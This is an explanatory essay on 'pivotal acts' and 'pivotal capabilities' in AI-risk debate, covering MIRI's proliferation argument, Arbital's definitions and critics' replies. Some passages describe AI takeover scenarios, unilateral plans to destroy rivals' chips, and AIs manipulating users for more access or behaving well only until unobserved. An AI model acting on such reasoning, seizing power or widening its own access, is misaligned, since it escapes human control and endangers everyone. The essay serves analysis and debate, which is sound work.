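# Pivotal acts and pivotal capabilities in plans to prevent an AI catastrophe

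## Why some plans to survive powerful AI depend on a decisive act

In writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that settles the outcome of AI development for the better, or drastically raises the chance that it ends well. A pivotal capability is an ability that would let an AI system and its operators carry out such an act. Both ideas developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone unless someone first takes drastic action to prevent it. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on these questions, defines the first term. The second has no published definition, so any definition of it is a reconstruction from scattered remarks.

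Having a tool that could prevent a disaster is different from preventing it. A town can burn down despite owning a fire engine if nobody drives it to the fire, and it can sometimes save itself without one by using buckets or a firebreak. The tool and the act are easier to confuse in the case of AI, because the argument that the world needs a decisive act often comes with a proposal for the AI that would perform it.

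### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the thinking work humans can do, though people dispute the exact threshold. One popular definition is a system that can automate most economically valuable work, but ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine intelligence, rejects this as a measure of intelligence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, uses a threshold more relevant here, "STEM-level AGI", which can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. Such a system could presumably invent things nobody can defend against. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every thinking task.

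Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, or at least not work against them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for it. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that almost all the difficulty lies in getting the risk below near-certain extinction, and that a team able to do that could reduce it much further with little extra work. This standard has little to do with disputes about which moral values an AI should hold.

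A task AGI carries out limited orders from its operators. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals autonomously. A task AGI may be easier to make safe because it can ask its operators what they meant and needs only enough power for the job at hand. The drawback is that its operators may be tempted to misuse it, since they control a very powerful tool for as long as it runs.

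The acute risk period is the time during which some group could destroy the world by building unaligned AGI and nothing reliably stops it. *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, uses the term more broadly. It includes nuclear war among the dangers and places the end of the period at a time when humanity has spread across the stars and no one act could destroy everyone. Nobody could end that period in a couple of years. In a statement of its strategic outlook, MIRI (2017) treated the end of the narrower period as something people could bring about with the right technology. It expected a stable period to follow, in which humanity could work out, without hurry, what kind of long-run future it wants.

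### The argument from proliferation

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several groups will become able to build AGI within months or years of one another.
2. An unaligned AGI above some level of ability can kill everyone, whichever group runs it.
3. If one group holds back, or builds its own AGI safely, the others can still build an unaligned one.
4. As long as that remains so, one of them eventually will.
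5. Survival therefore requires a change that covers every group, and the change has to come before the least careful of them acts.

In the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky expects the ability to destroy the world with AI to spread because GPUs (the chips that run most AI) are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He predicts that two years after the leading group gains this ability, five other groups will have it too. The number will keep growing after that, he argues, because an AGI project will need a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power.

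He argues that even if every powerful group held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. This is a large exception, and plans to stop AI by international agreement depend on it.

A careful group's success does not get around it either. Suppose one laboratory builds an AI that harms nobody. A sponge, Yudkowsky remarks, also harms nobody, and building a sponge does nothing about the rival laboratory that catches up six months later. (Whether an AI could be too weak to be dangerous and still strong enough to stop the rival is a separate dispute.)

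An example with invented numbers shows how the risk grows with the number of groups building powerful AI and the years they spend doing it. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of destroying the world in any year, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With five groups, a 10% yearly risk each and ten years of exposure, the chance of survival is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent. If one of the five becomes perfectly safe, survival rises only to 0.9^40, or 1.5%. If all five halve their risk, it rises to about 8%. But if something ends the exposure after the first year, it rises to 0.9^5, or 59%. On these assumptions, the length of the acute risk period matters far more than the safety of any one group. These are strong assumptions, however, because the formula ignores the possibility that one group's safe AI could protect people from another group's dangerous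 AI.

Yudkowsky estimated how much time there would be for such an act in a written conversation on 5 September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful about alignment. He expected that after AGI became possible to build, and then to scale to dangerously superhuman levels, only a very few actors would have it for 3 months to 2 years. In his view, somebody must use that time to do something that prevents the world from being destroyed once too many actors have the code. He called this "flipping the gameboard". His usual example, which he says he does not plan to carry out, is a swarm of self-replicating machines that melts every GPU on the planet.

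The range of 3 months to 2 years describes a best case, in which "a lot of other social difficulties got resolved" first, so he presumably expected worse in the ordinary case. He gave no model or data for it in the conversation. He also asked readers not to present anything in the exchange as his main idea, and to report it as what he said that day, so the range should be read only as his view in September 2021.

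Bensinger sees a similar degree of urgency, but he counts from when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working STEM-level AGI within a year, which may be well before the system exists. He thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of that point, and plausibly within three months or a year. He notes that people with decades to work could try things, fail, learn, and build political will. Without the time pressure, the case for a single dramatic action would be much weaker.

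### From a needed change to a needed AI

The argument so far shows the need for a change that covers every group, but not the need for an AGI to bring it about. Yudkowsky argued for that step separately in his exchange with Ngo. He said that if people could carry out such an act without superintelligence, they could do it now, "but no such human-doable act apparently exists so far as I can tell". This claim rests on his not having found one. He may be right, but a counterexample would refute it without affecting the claim that dangerous AI will spread.

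Bensinger wants people to use AGI for a pivotal act "or find some other way" to pause AI development, and he allows that the pause might come before anyone reaches STEM-level AGI.

The fullest version of the chain comes from MIRI, which in 2017 reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Such a future requires a stable period, which requires ending the acute risk period, which in turn requires some risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was for a task AGI to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs. The group that built this AGI would need a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and a good understanding of how its system worked. It would also be wise to give the system only the abilities the job required, because every added ability is one more thing to align.

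The follow-up note *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that this list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things turned out well. It was not MIRI's own plan, as some readers had thought, and MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. A footnote to the original also allowed for less probable routes to a good outcome that were still worth some of the world's resources. So even in the original, the step from "somebody must end the risk" to "somebody must do it with an AGI" was a judgment of likelihood.

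People can make two basic mistakes when reasoning about decisive acts. One is to conclude that the world will be saved just because a powerful AI exists. The other is to conclude that somebody must build a particular AI just because a decisive act is needed.

### How fast abilities spread at present

Nobody can measure how quickly lethal AGI would spread. The closest guide is the lag between the best closed AI models, which people can use only through the developer, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can strip out its safeguards.

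In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as the strongest closed models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

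Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months across a broad mix of abilities between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists an earlier estimate of around three months, from October 2025, and one of six to seven months for hacking ability, from October 2026. An August 2025 finding on the page is that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, which bears on the later stages of proliferation.

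The gap may now be widening. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States tightens its rules on rented chips and American companies get better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so open-weight models would probably fall further behind too. But the same article places OpenAI, Google and Meta between the leader, Anthropic, and the best Chinese model, so slowing China would still leave several companies close behind the leader.

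Lags of three to ten months all fall within Yudkowsky's range, mostly towards its short end, so the claim that rivals follow within months looks sound for existing AI. It is less certain to hold for AGI. These figures compare public models, and a company that kept a dangerous system to itself would leave its rivals no outputs to copy, which might lengthen its lead considerably. The argument depends just as much on a single unaligned system being able to kill everyone, which the figures don't measure.

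### Researchers who reject the premise

Many researchers who take the danger seriously do not accept that survival depends on one decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone recognised the risk. But he doubted that a pivotal act by an aligned AI is the only way to keep unaligned systems from being built. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch accepted that humanity may need to change course, but proposed that many people and institutions could bring this about through separate acts. He granted that this takes more coordination, but thought it might be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

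It is hard to tell how many people think a pivotal act is necessary. One commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* guessed that most people who think so are unwilling to discuss it in public because they fear how the discussion would go. If so, their view is underrepresented in published writing.

Some critics dispute that the spread of AGI would lead to extinction. They expect governments and large companies to stay well ahead of everyone else and to use stronger AI to contain weaker AI by uncovering its plans, cutting off its money and computing power, and repairing the damage it does. A reckless group's AGI would then be a serious crime problem, and, contrary to the formula above, five groups with dangerous systems would not make extinction nearly certain. Yudkowsky's side replies that an AGI able to do original science could find an attack that no defender has prepared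 for, and that it needs to succeed only once.

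## What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes nearly everything people call important, because most good deeds have no effect after that long. Arbital's more practical and familiar wording is that a pivotal act secures a win or drastically raises the chance of one. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which does equally lasting harm.

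These two wordings don't quite match. An action could drastically raise the chance of a win and everyone could still die, in which case it would make no difference a billion years later. Arbital's main example fits the wording about chances better, so an act can be pivotal without being enough to ensure a win.

### Why Arbital guards the term

A guarded term is one defined narrowly on purpose, in the expectation that people will try to stretch it. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen when someone's project turns out to matter less than they had hoped. They can look for a chain of consequences by which it might still help save the world, and if they allow themselves enough steps, they will usually find one.

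Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher applies for money to write a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, which is much easier to finish than research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. If the funder asks what trucks have to do with extinction, the researcher can answer that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if all of this is true, growth and hostility between countries each depend on thousands of other things, so the paper would hardly affect anyone's chance of survival.

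One sign Arbital looks for in particular that an action is not pivotal is that it adds only one of many inputs to a large pool of good things. A machine that only proves theorems chosen in advance fits this pattern, because it adds to mathematics, which is one of many things that help alignment research. A pivotal act changes the situation for everyone fairly directly, and usually produces something that nobody would otherwise have had.

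Arbital describes the trucking grant as a bait and switch, in which the risk of extinction attracts money that then pays for research universities would have done anyway. Arbital concedes that this kind of rule would be unnecessary if people could reliably estimate how much each project improves the odds, but thinks that unlikely. The test is therefore a rough substitute for measurement, and it can fail in both directions. One contributor might supply nearly everything in a pool, as an AI would if it did a thousand times more alignment research than all humans combined, and many things that nobody else would have made are useless.

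### A deck of cards

Arbital illustrates the definition with a deck of cards dealt one at a time. The aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones, and the other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and stock-trading software. Dealing continues until an ace or some other card that stops the game turns up.

The illustration is a response to the claim that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because customers want voice assistants. Companies may well build the assistants first, but this doesn't prevent anybody from building general AI later.

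Lesser cards delay the first ace but don't change the odds that it is red. Suppose a shuffled deck has 90 lesser cards and 10 aces, one of them red. The first ace turns up at about the 9th card on average and has a 10% chance of being red. If someone adds 900 lesser cards and reshuffles, the first ace turns up at about the 91st card on average, but it still has a 10% chance of being red.

Arbital says that a card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, or slowed the dealing by 1%, would not be. A joker that permanently kept every ace from turning up would be "astronomically significant", Arbital's term for anything that makes a difference on this scale, good or bad. Arbital adds that such a joker would not necessarily be good, presumably because a world that never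 built a superintelligence would also miss the benefits of a good one.

With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% would save 80 million lives on average, and Arbital calls such an improvement highly desirable. An act can therefore be worth doing without being pivotal.

Arbital doesn't say how large a change has to be to count as drastic, and the two examples are far apart. Raising the probability of a good outcome from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. Raising it from 50% to 51% multiplies them by about 1.04. If the effects of the smaller improvements multiplied and didn't overlap, about 110 of them would do as much as the larger one, although none of them would be pivotal.

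### Uploads, cancer and world government

In Arbital's main example, an AI can build machines molecule by molecule, but its designers have kept it from modelling human minds in much detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software with as little error as possible. They use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

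At that speed a researcher can do 27 years of thinking in a day. If the nearest rival is six months behind, each of the fifty has about 5,000 years to work on alignment before the rival catches up. They might not be able to use all of that time, because experiments on outside equipment would still take as long as they do now. Arbital assumes only decades or centuries of unhurried work, which they could finish in days or weeks.

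Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it changes what the fifty ought to do, even though it doesn't slow down the rival and the fifty may never solve the problem. Before the upload, they were racing the rest of the world at equal speed and had to hurry, but now they can check everything many times over. The upload also passes the pool test easily, because without it there would be no uploads.

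Curing cancer would save millions of lives a year, but Arbital lists it as a non-pivotal event because it would leave the alignment problem unchanged. One could repeat the trucking argument and say that some of the people saved would be alignment researchers, one of whom might make the crucial discovery. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is on the same list because it would also leave the alignment problem unchanged.

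Arbital classes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, without explaining why. Such a government would clearly change the rules for everyone. Whether it would also change the odds of a catastrophe depends on what it monitored, how long it lasted, and what people did in the meantime. If it watched laboratories but missed a new method that needed few chips, it would only delay a catastrophe. If it held for a century while researchers solved alignment, it would remove most of the risk. If it lasted forever and never allowed anyone to build a superintelligence, it would end the risk from superintelligence. Arbital puts "dangerous" in quotation marks, perhaps to suggest that such a government might watch the wrong technologies.

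Intelligence enhancement can be pivotal, borderline or not pivotal. Arbital counts it as potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people become qualitatively smarter than anyone who has not had the treatment. A widely used gene therapy that brought everybody up to an IQ of at least 120 is borderline. An expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart is not pivotal. The gene therapy is probably only borderline because the hardest research depends on the very best minds, which it wouldn't improve. It would also help the people who are building dangerous AI.

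### How the meaning shifted

The term dates from 2015, when it appeared on Arbital. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the LessWrong writer Raemon recalls hearing almost nobody discuss it until 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021, and Raemon suspects that most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the definition.

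"Pivotal" originally applied to any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, so an AI that killed everyone was pivotal too. That made it hard to say how difficult pivotal events were to bring about, because destroying the world looked far easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021, the day after Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo appeared on LessWrong, one of the people discussing it edited the Arbital entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that "pivotal act" covered only good events.

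The edit also removed a less obvious part of the old entry, which counted an event as pivotal if it changed the conditions that would later decide between a win and a loss, even if it didn't drastically change the odds right away. The upload fits that description very well. Under the new wording, it qualifies only if it makes a win much more likely, so anyone who thinks the fifty researchers would probably fail anyway has a reason to exclude it.

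In common use, the meaning has become narrower in one way and looser in another. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an entry on the AI risk Q&A site AISafety.info, says the term typically refers to a unilateral action with powerful AI that aims to reduce AI risk, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Its example is an AI that systematically destroys the hardware other developers need. An action with this aim counts even if it fails, whereas on Arbital an action has to improve the odds. The entry also says a human attack on a single AI laboratory might count in typical use, which isn't entirely consistent with its definition because such an attack needs no AI. It reports that Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant an act involving powerful AI. This seems inconsistent with Arbital, whose list includes human intelligence enhancement and doesn't require an AI to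 produce it.

Mayer (2023) complains in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many people think "pivotal act" means a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI. Critch objects mostly to plans of this kind, in which one developer forcibly shuts down all the others.

Even people who try to protect the definition can get it wrong. An October 2024 post in LessWrong's list *Pivotal Acts* explains why shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy much time. Its original title called a system that does this a "pivotal act AI", but the author changed it after a reader objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another reader pointed out that the definition doesn't require ample time either. Arbital counts the fifty uploads as pivotal, though they get no extra calendar time.

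The term has also changed in *AGI Ruin*. The essay used "pivotal act" when Yudkowsky posted it on LessWrong in June 2022. The edition now on MIRI's website uses "pivotal use" in the two main passages on the subject but keeps "pivotal act" in a later one. A pivotal use is a large task, carried out with an AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. This excludes anything people do without an AGI. The new term is also closer to the idea of a capability, since a tool can have a use that nobody has tried yet.

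Each meaning lets in different plans:

| Event | Decisive event, good or bad (Arbital until November 2021) | Good decisive event (Arbital since then) | Unilateral action with powerful AI to hold others back (common use) | Use of an AGI to stop others building a lethal one (MIRI's "pivotal use") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaligned AI takes over the world | Yes | No | No | No |
| A task AGI uploads fifty researchers | Yes | Yes | No | Only if their work then stops the others |
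| A treatment developed without AI makes some people far smarter than anyone today | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One company's AGI destroys every rival's chips | Yes | Yes, if it greatly improves the long-run odds | Yes | Yes, if rivals can't rebuild |
| A world government monitors dangerous technology | Borderline | Borderline | No | No |

The differences matter most in the claim that survival requires a pivotal act. Under Arbital's current definition, the claim is fairly modest. If the world is heading for disaster, something has to improve the odds drastically, and the only question is whether that takes one act or many smaller ones. Under the common meaning, the claim is much more controversial, because it says that somebody has to use powerful AI against everyone else's projects. A writer who defends the modest claim and then concludes that a company should build an AGI to disable its rivals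 has switched meanings.

Raemon's main complaint is that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the card deck analogy, a delay only adds ordinary cards. One commenter under the post replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to use the extra time to reach a good outcome. If somebody has a plan that is sure to work provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years is enough. Otherwise the delay has to last until the problem is solved, and the commenter thought that Yudkowsky's own examples were of this kind. Several people who had proposed only a delay seem not to have noticed that they also needed a way to use the time until someone told them.

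### Whether the term misleads

Another commenter under Raemon's post thought people should stop using the term. The commenter argued that it falsely divides actions into pivotal ones and the rest, when their effects lie on a continuous scale. It also encourages people to invent heroic schemes, which usually don't make complex systems safe. A special forces team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor properly, but nuclear plants get most of their safety from layers of ordinary precautions that stop one failure from causing another. The commenter suspected that searching for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenged readers to name one pivotal act from the past three billion years.

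The reply was almost certainly by Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI. (The source page doesn't print names, but a third commenter attributed the position to him and got an answer in the first person.) It argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. It also argued that a general rule about complex systems can't be used to determine whether a particular case is an exception, and that the lack of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence because AGI would be unprecedented. It added that people who refuse to describe specific events may feel more hopeful only because they have never had to make a plan and look for its flaws.

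The objector answered that this conflated two claims. The objector found it very implausible that no gradual route to safety exists, but reasonable that such routes exist and the world won't take one without deliberate effort. As AI grows more powerful, developers may have commercial reasons to want alignment, because aligned systems work better. The objector didn't claim that this pressure would be enough, but thought such forces could become strong enough without any event that people recognised as important at the time.

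The essay *Continuity Assumptions* makes a similar objection. It lists "weak acts" and "pivotal acts" alongside other supposed opposites, such as weak systems that can't help with alignment and strong systems that could help but will kill everyone by default if unaligned. Someone who accepts all these divisions will conclude that almost nothing learned from today's AI applies to dangerous AI. Each division needs its own evidence, which a definition of "pivotal" can't provide.

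The objector is right that the boundary is artificial, as the 110 small cards show. A gradual route to safety is also possible in theory. Suppose five groups each start with a 10% chance per year of destroying the world. If every group halves its risk each year, the world has about a 36% chance of surviving indefinitely, without anything that looks like a decisive act in any single year. But if every group cuts its risk by only a tenth each year, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Gradual improvement therefore has to be very fast and include the most reckless group. Commercial pressure might quickly improve the products of large companies, but it is much less likely to influence a group that doesn't care about safety, or to expose a system that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving differently.

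The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker than it looks, because engineers improved those plants partly by studying accidents, and nobody could study a first serious AGI accident that killed everyone. This objection depends on the first serious accident being that bad, which many researchers doubt. The reply's point about novelty is also reasonable, but it counts against both sides. If AGI is so new that history is little guide to it, nobody can be very confident that gradual measures will fail.

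The complaint about heroic schemes has held up better. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes making people smarter and giving researchers more time to think, yet in common use the term came to mean destroying other people's hardware. This may be due to Yudkowsky's usual example, melting every GPU, rather than the term itself, since people tend to remember the example. Commenters under the post wondered whether a duller name such as "gigayear benefit" would have kept its meaning longer. One replied that jargon always changes meaning and that writers should use more words instead.

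Another commenter, who was unsure about the whole approach, suggested that people who dislike the term should drop it rather than water it down. The commenter added that these people would still have to explain how their plans get the world out of the acute risk period, because many vaguely helpful plans might not achieve that even if they were all carried out. The objector agreed that the question was worth asking but still thought that many small changes could add up.

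## What makes a capability pivotal

Anyone who proposes a pivotal act has to say what would make it possible, which is usually something a future AI could do. Few writers name this ability. *Pivotal act*, a set of rough notes on a personal wiki, uses the phrase "pivotal capability" and lists the difference between the capability and the act as something to clarify. The notes also use the phrase to exclude an AI that proves theorems, because it is unclear how anyone could get from the theorems to a pivotal act.

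If theorem proving does not count as pivotal because there is no known way to use it to carry out a pivotal act, then an ability that can be used that way should count. One possible reconstruction of the definition is therefore that a capability is pivotal if its holders could use it to carry out at least one pivotal act, in Arbital's current sense.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a machine learning system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Philosophers have long discussed a similar theory about people, the "conditional analysis", which holds that someone has an ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abilities*, 2010). Critics have found many problems with this theory, but it is a useful start.

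A capability is pivotal only if the AI's operators would succeed when they tried to use it. Suppose an unaligned superintelligence could easily destroy every AI chip in the world, but if its operators ordered it to do so, it might kill them instead. The operators don't have a pivotal capability, because they can't direct the AI to do the job.

Success by luck doesn't count either, because nobody can plan around it. The Encyclopedia describes a distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. A person who hit keys at random and happened to type a working design for a new medicine would also have been able to design it only in the simple sense.

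How reliable a capability must be to count as pivotal depends on how badly things would go without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 10% if nobody acts and 90% if a certain act succeeds. The operators would succeed half the time, and failure would kill everyone. Trying raises the chance of a good outcome to 45%, so even this unreliable capability is pivotal. But if the chance without acting were 60%, trying would lower it to 45%, and the same capability would not be pivotal. Two people who agree about what an AI can do may therefore disagree about whether its capability is pivotal, because one of them is more optimistic about what will happen if nobody uses it.

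### Arbital's "relevant" agent

The nearest published idea is in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent*. An agent is relevant if it is powerful enough to be a "game-changer" in humanity's larger dilemma. It is irrelevant if the problems it can solve and the tasks its operators allow it to perform would leave the situation largely unchanged. One way to check is to write out the whole plan for reaching a good outcome and look for a step that requires a miracle.

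Arbital's positive example is an agent that solves the inverse protein folding problem (finding a protein that folds into a desired shape). It uses such proteins to develop nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) in stages, and then shuts down other AI projects. Its programmers must also have good reason to think it is safe enough to authorise.

The idea responds to safety proposals that restrict an AI so severely that it can't help with the larger problem. Proposals that let the AI do enough to help tend to run into all the usual safety problems. According to Arbital, finding a limited AI that is both relevant and much easier to make safe is an open problem.

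Arbital counts an agent as relevant even if it can only bring about bad outcomes or is only one part of a larger plan. The definition of a pivotal capability is stricter on both points. An AI that supplies one of ten missing parts of a plan may be relevant, but it doesn't provide a pivotal capability, because its operators still can't carry out the act. Without this restriction, "pivotal capability" would soon cover almost anything useful, as "pivotal act" did. It would even include electricity, which is part of every plan to save the world with AI.

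### Someone has to know a route

A person can have an ability without knowing what to do with it, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retired ski instructor whose body can no longer manage the slopes, but who still seems to know how to ski and can teach others. Similarly, when Yudkowsky describes machines that would melt every GPU, he has an idea of what to do but no means of doing it. The owners of a very powerful AI might have the opposite problem of being able to act without knowing what to do.

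An ability counts as pivotal only if someone knows a route from it to preventing a catastrophe. An ability with an undiscovered route could reasonably be called a hidden pivotal capability, but operators can't act on a route that nobody has found, and a plan that relies on one is missing a step. An ability can therefore become pivotal without any change to the AI when someone thinks of a use for it. It can also stop being pivotal when someone finds a flaw in the only known route.

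People can foresee a powerful technology long before they know how to build it. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anybody built one. Wells knew that radioactive decay released a great deal of energy but didn't know how to release it quickly. Pimpale takes this as a sign that people can identify dangerous technologies in advance, which seems fair, but a government that read the novel in 1914 could not have begun to build a bomb from it.

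The operators could perhaps ask the AI for a plan, but they would need a way to tell a good one from a bad or treacherous one. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky imagines showing a modern air conditioner's design to someone from the Middle Ages, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a room because it depends on physical laws they had never heard of. Operators might understand a superintelligence's plan no better, and could use it only if they already had good reason to trust the system.

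The same example shows why "not pivotal" doesn't mean "safe". Yudkowsky argued that people can't list everything a smarter mind might try. An AI may find a harmful use for an ability that its operators consider useless. So if no one knows how an ability could lead to a pivotal act, that is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on it, but it isn't evidence that the AI is harmless.

### Rivals and time

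An ability can also stop being pivotal because other people acquire it. Pimpale describes how, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior military officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Once the Soviets had bombers, and later long-range missiles, the chance of attacking without massive retaliation dwindled, even though American bombs were no weaker than before.

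The essay on MIRI's website uses the same point to explain why people can't stop dangerous AI with the abilities they already have. They would be opposed by others who are roughly as capable.

Some capabilities remain just as useful after a rival copies them. A country that invents a vaccine loses nothing when its rival makes the vaccine too. The ability to destroy other people's chips may become less useful, because a rival with an equally good AI might protect its chips or quickly make more. In Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers, the effect of copying depends on what the rival does with its own uploads. If they work on safety, everyone gains, but if they build a more powerful AI as fast as possible, the original fifty lose the extra time that made uploading them pivotal.

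Writers disagree about how large a lead in AI has to be to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors who have today's AI, but not over competitors who are only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves very rapidly, because AI could go from about human level to far above it in that time.

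Whether a lead is decisive depends on how much changes during it. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Pimpale expects the current kind of AI to take months or years to go from human level to strongly superintelligent, with several projects improving at once, which would make a decisive lead less likely. The lead also has to last long enough to carry out the act, so a group that needs eight months can't rely on being four months ahead.

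In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI describes a common objection to the idea that a small team could threaten the whole world with an AI. The objection is that some larger actor, such as a government, will already have a slightly worse AI that is good enough to contain the threat. Soares answers that natural selection worked continuously on animals and still produced one species that far outdid the others, for example in how fast and high it can travel using machines.

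Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar argument, pointing out that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one chapter of the book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's reply that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. This is a good reason to doubt that more intelligence always brings more power, but it doesn't much help the government with the slightly worse AI. If nearly all the power came with the last small step, a rival one step behind could still be hopelessly outmatched. One example from evolution can't settle how AI will develop, but it does show that a small gap in ability can produce a large difference in power.

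### Models, tools and permissions

A pivotal capability belongs to a system that includes the trained AI model, its tools, its permissions and the people who run it, though people often attribute capabilities to the model alone.

Philosophers distinguish between specific and general abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the *specific* ability to serve. An equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racquet can't serve now, but she still has the *general* ability because she has learned to serve and has often done it.

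A model on a disconnected hard drive may have a general ability to design molecular machines, but nobody can use that ability until somebody runs the model on enough computers and gives it access to a laboratory. A general ability is enough for a plan only if the operators can supply whatever is missing in time, just as a skilled player without a racquet can play a match only if she can borrow one and get to the court before it starts.

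The Encyclopedia also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on what someone is like inside, from wide abilities, which also depend on surroundings. Two perfect duplicates would therefore have the same narrow abilities but could differ in their wide ones. This distinction fits AI even better because a model file, unlike a person, can be copied exactly. One copy might run a well-equipped laboratory while an identical copy answers questions about cooking, and only the first might give its operators a pivotal capability. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these two situations.

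AI safety researchers call the resources and opportunities available to a system its affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI that is capable of writing to people but can't do so without access to an email system. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords may be able to get itself more computers or wider permissions. The paper also warns that an advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access, so operators don't have complete control over which abilities their system can use.

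*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post about when humanity would lose control of its future, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This definition takes an agent's situation into account. A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop with little money would hardly defeat humanity. The author replied that such an agent would not qualify unless it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. An AI sealed in a perfect simulation, unable to affect anything outside, would have no strategic power, however clever it was.

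Whether an ability is pivotal also depends on where it works. The Encyclopedia calls an ability "local" if its owner can use it only in a narrow range of conditions, like that of a tennis player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind. An AI that can build molecular machines in one carefully controlled laboratory might be able to make a brain scanner there but be unable to operate billions of molecular machines outdoors.

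Permissions are harder to classify. On the definition used here, a limit prevents a capability from being pivotal only if the designers built the AI without the ability, or if nobody can lift the limit without making the system unsafe. If the operators could remove the limit by typing a new instruction, they and the AI together already have the larger ability and have chosen not to use it. Arbital, by contrast, treats an AI as irrelevant if its operators have authorised it only for an unimportant task.

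### World domination and cognitive superpowers

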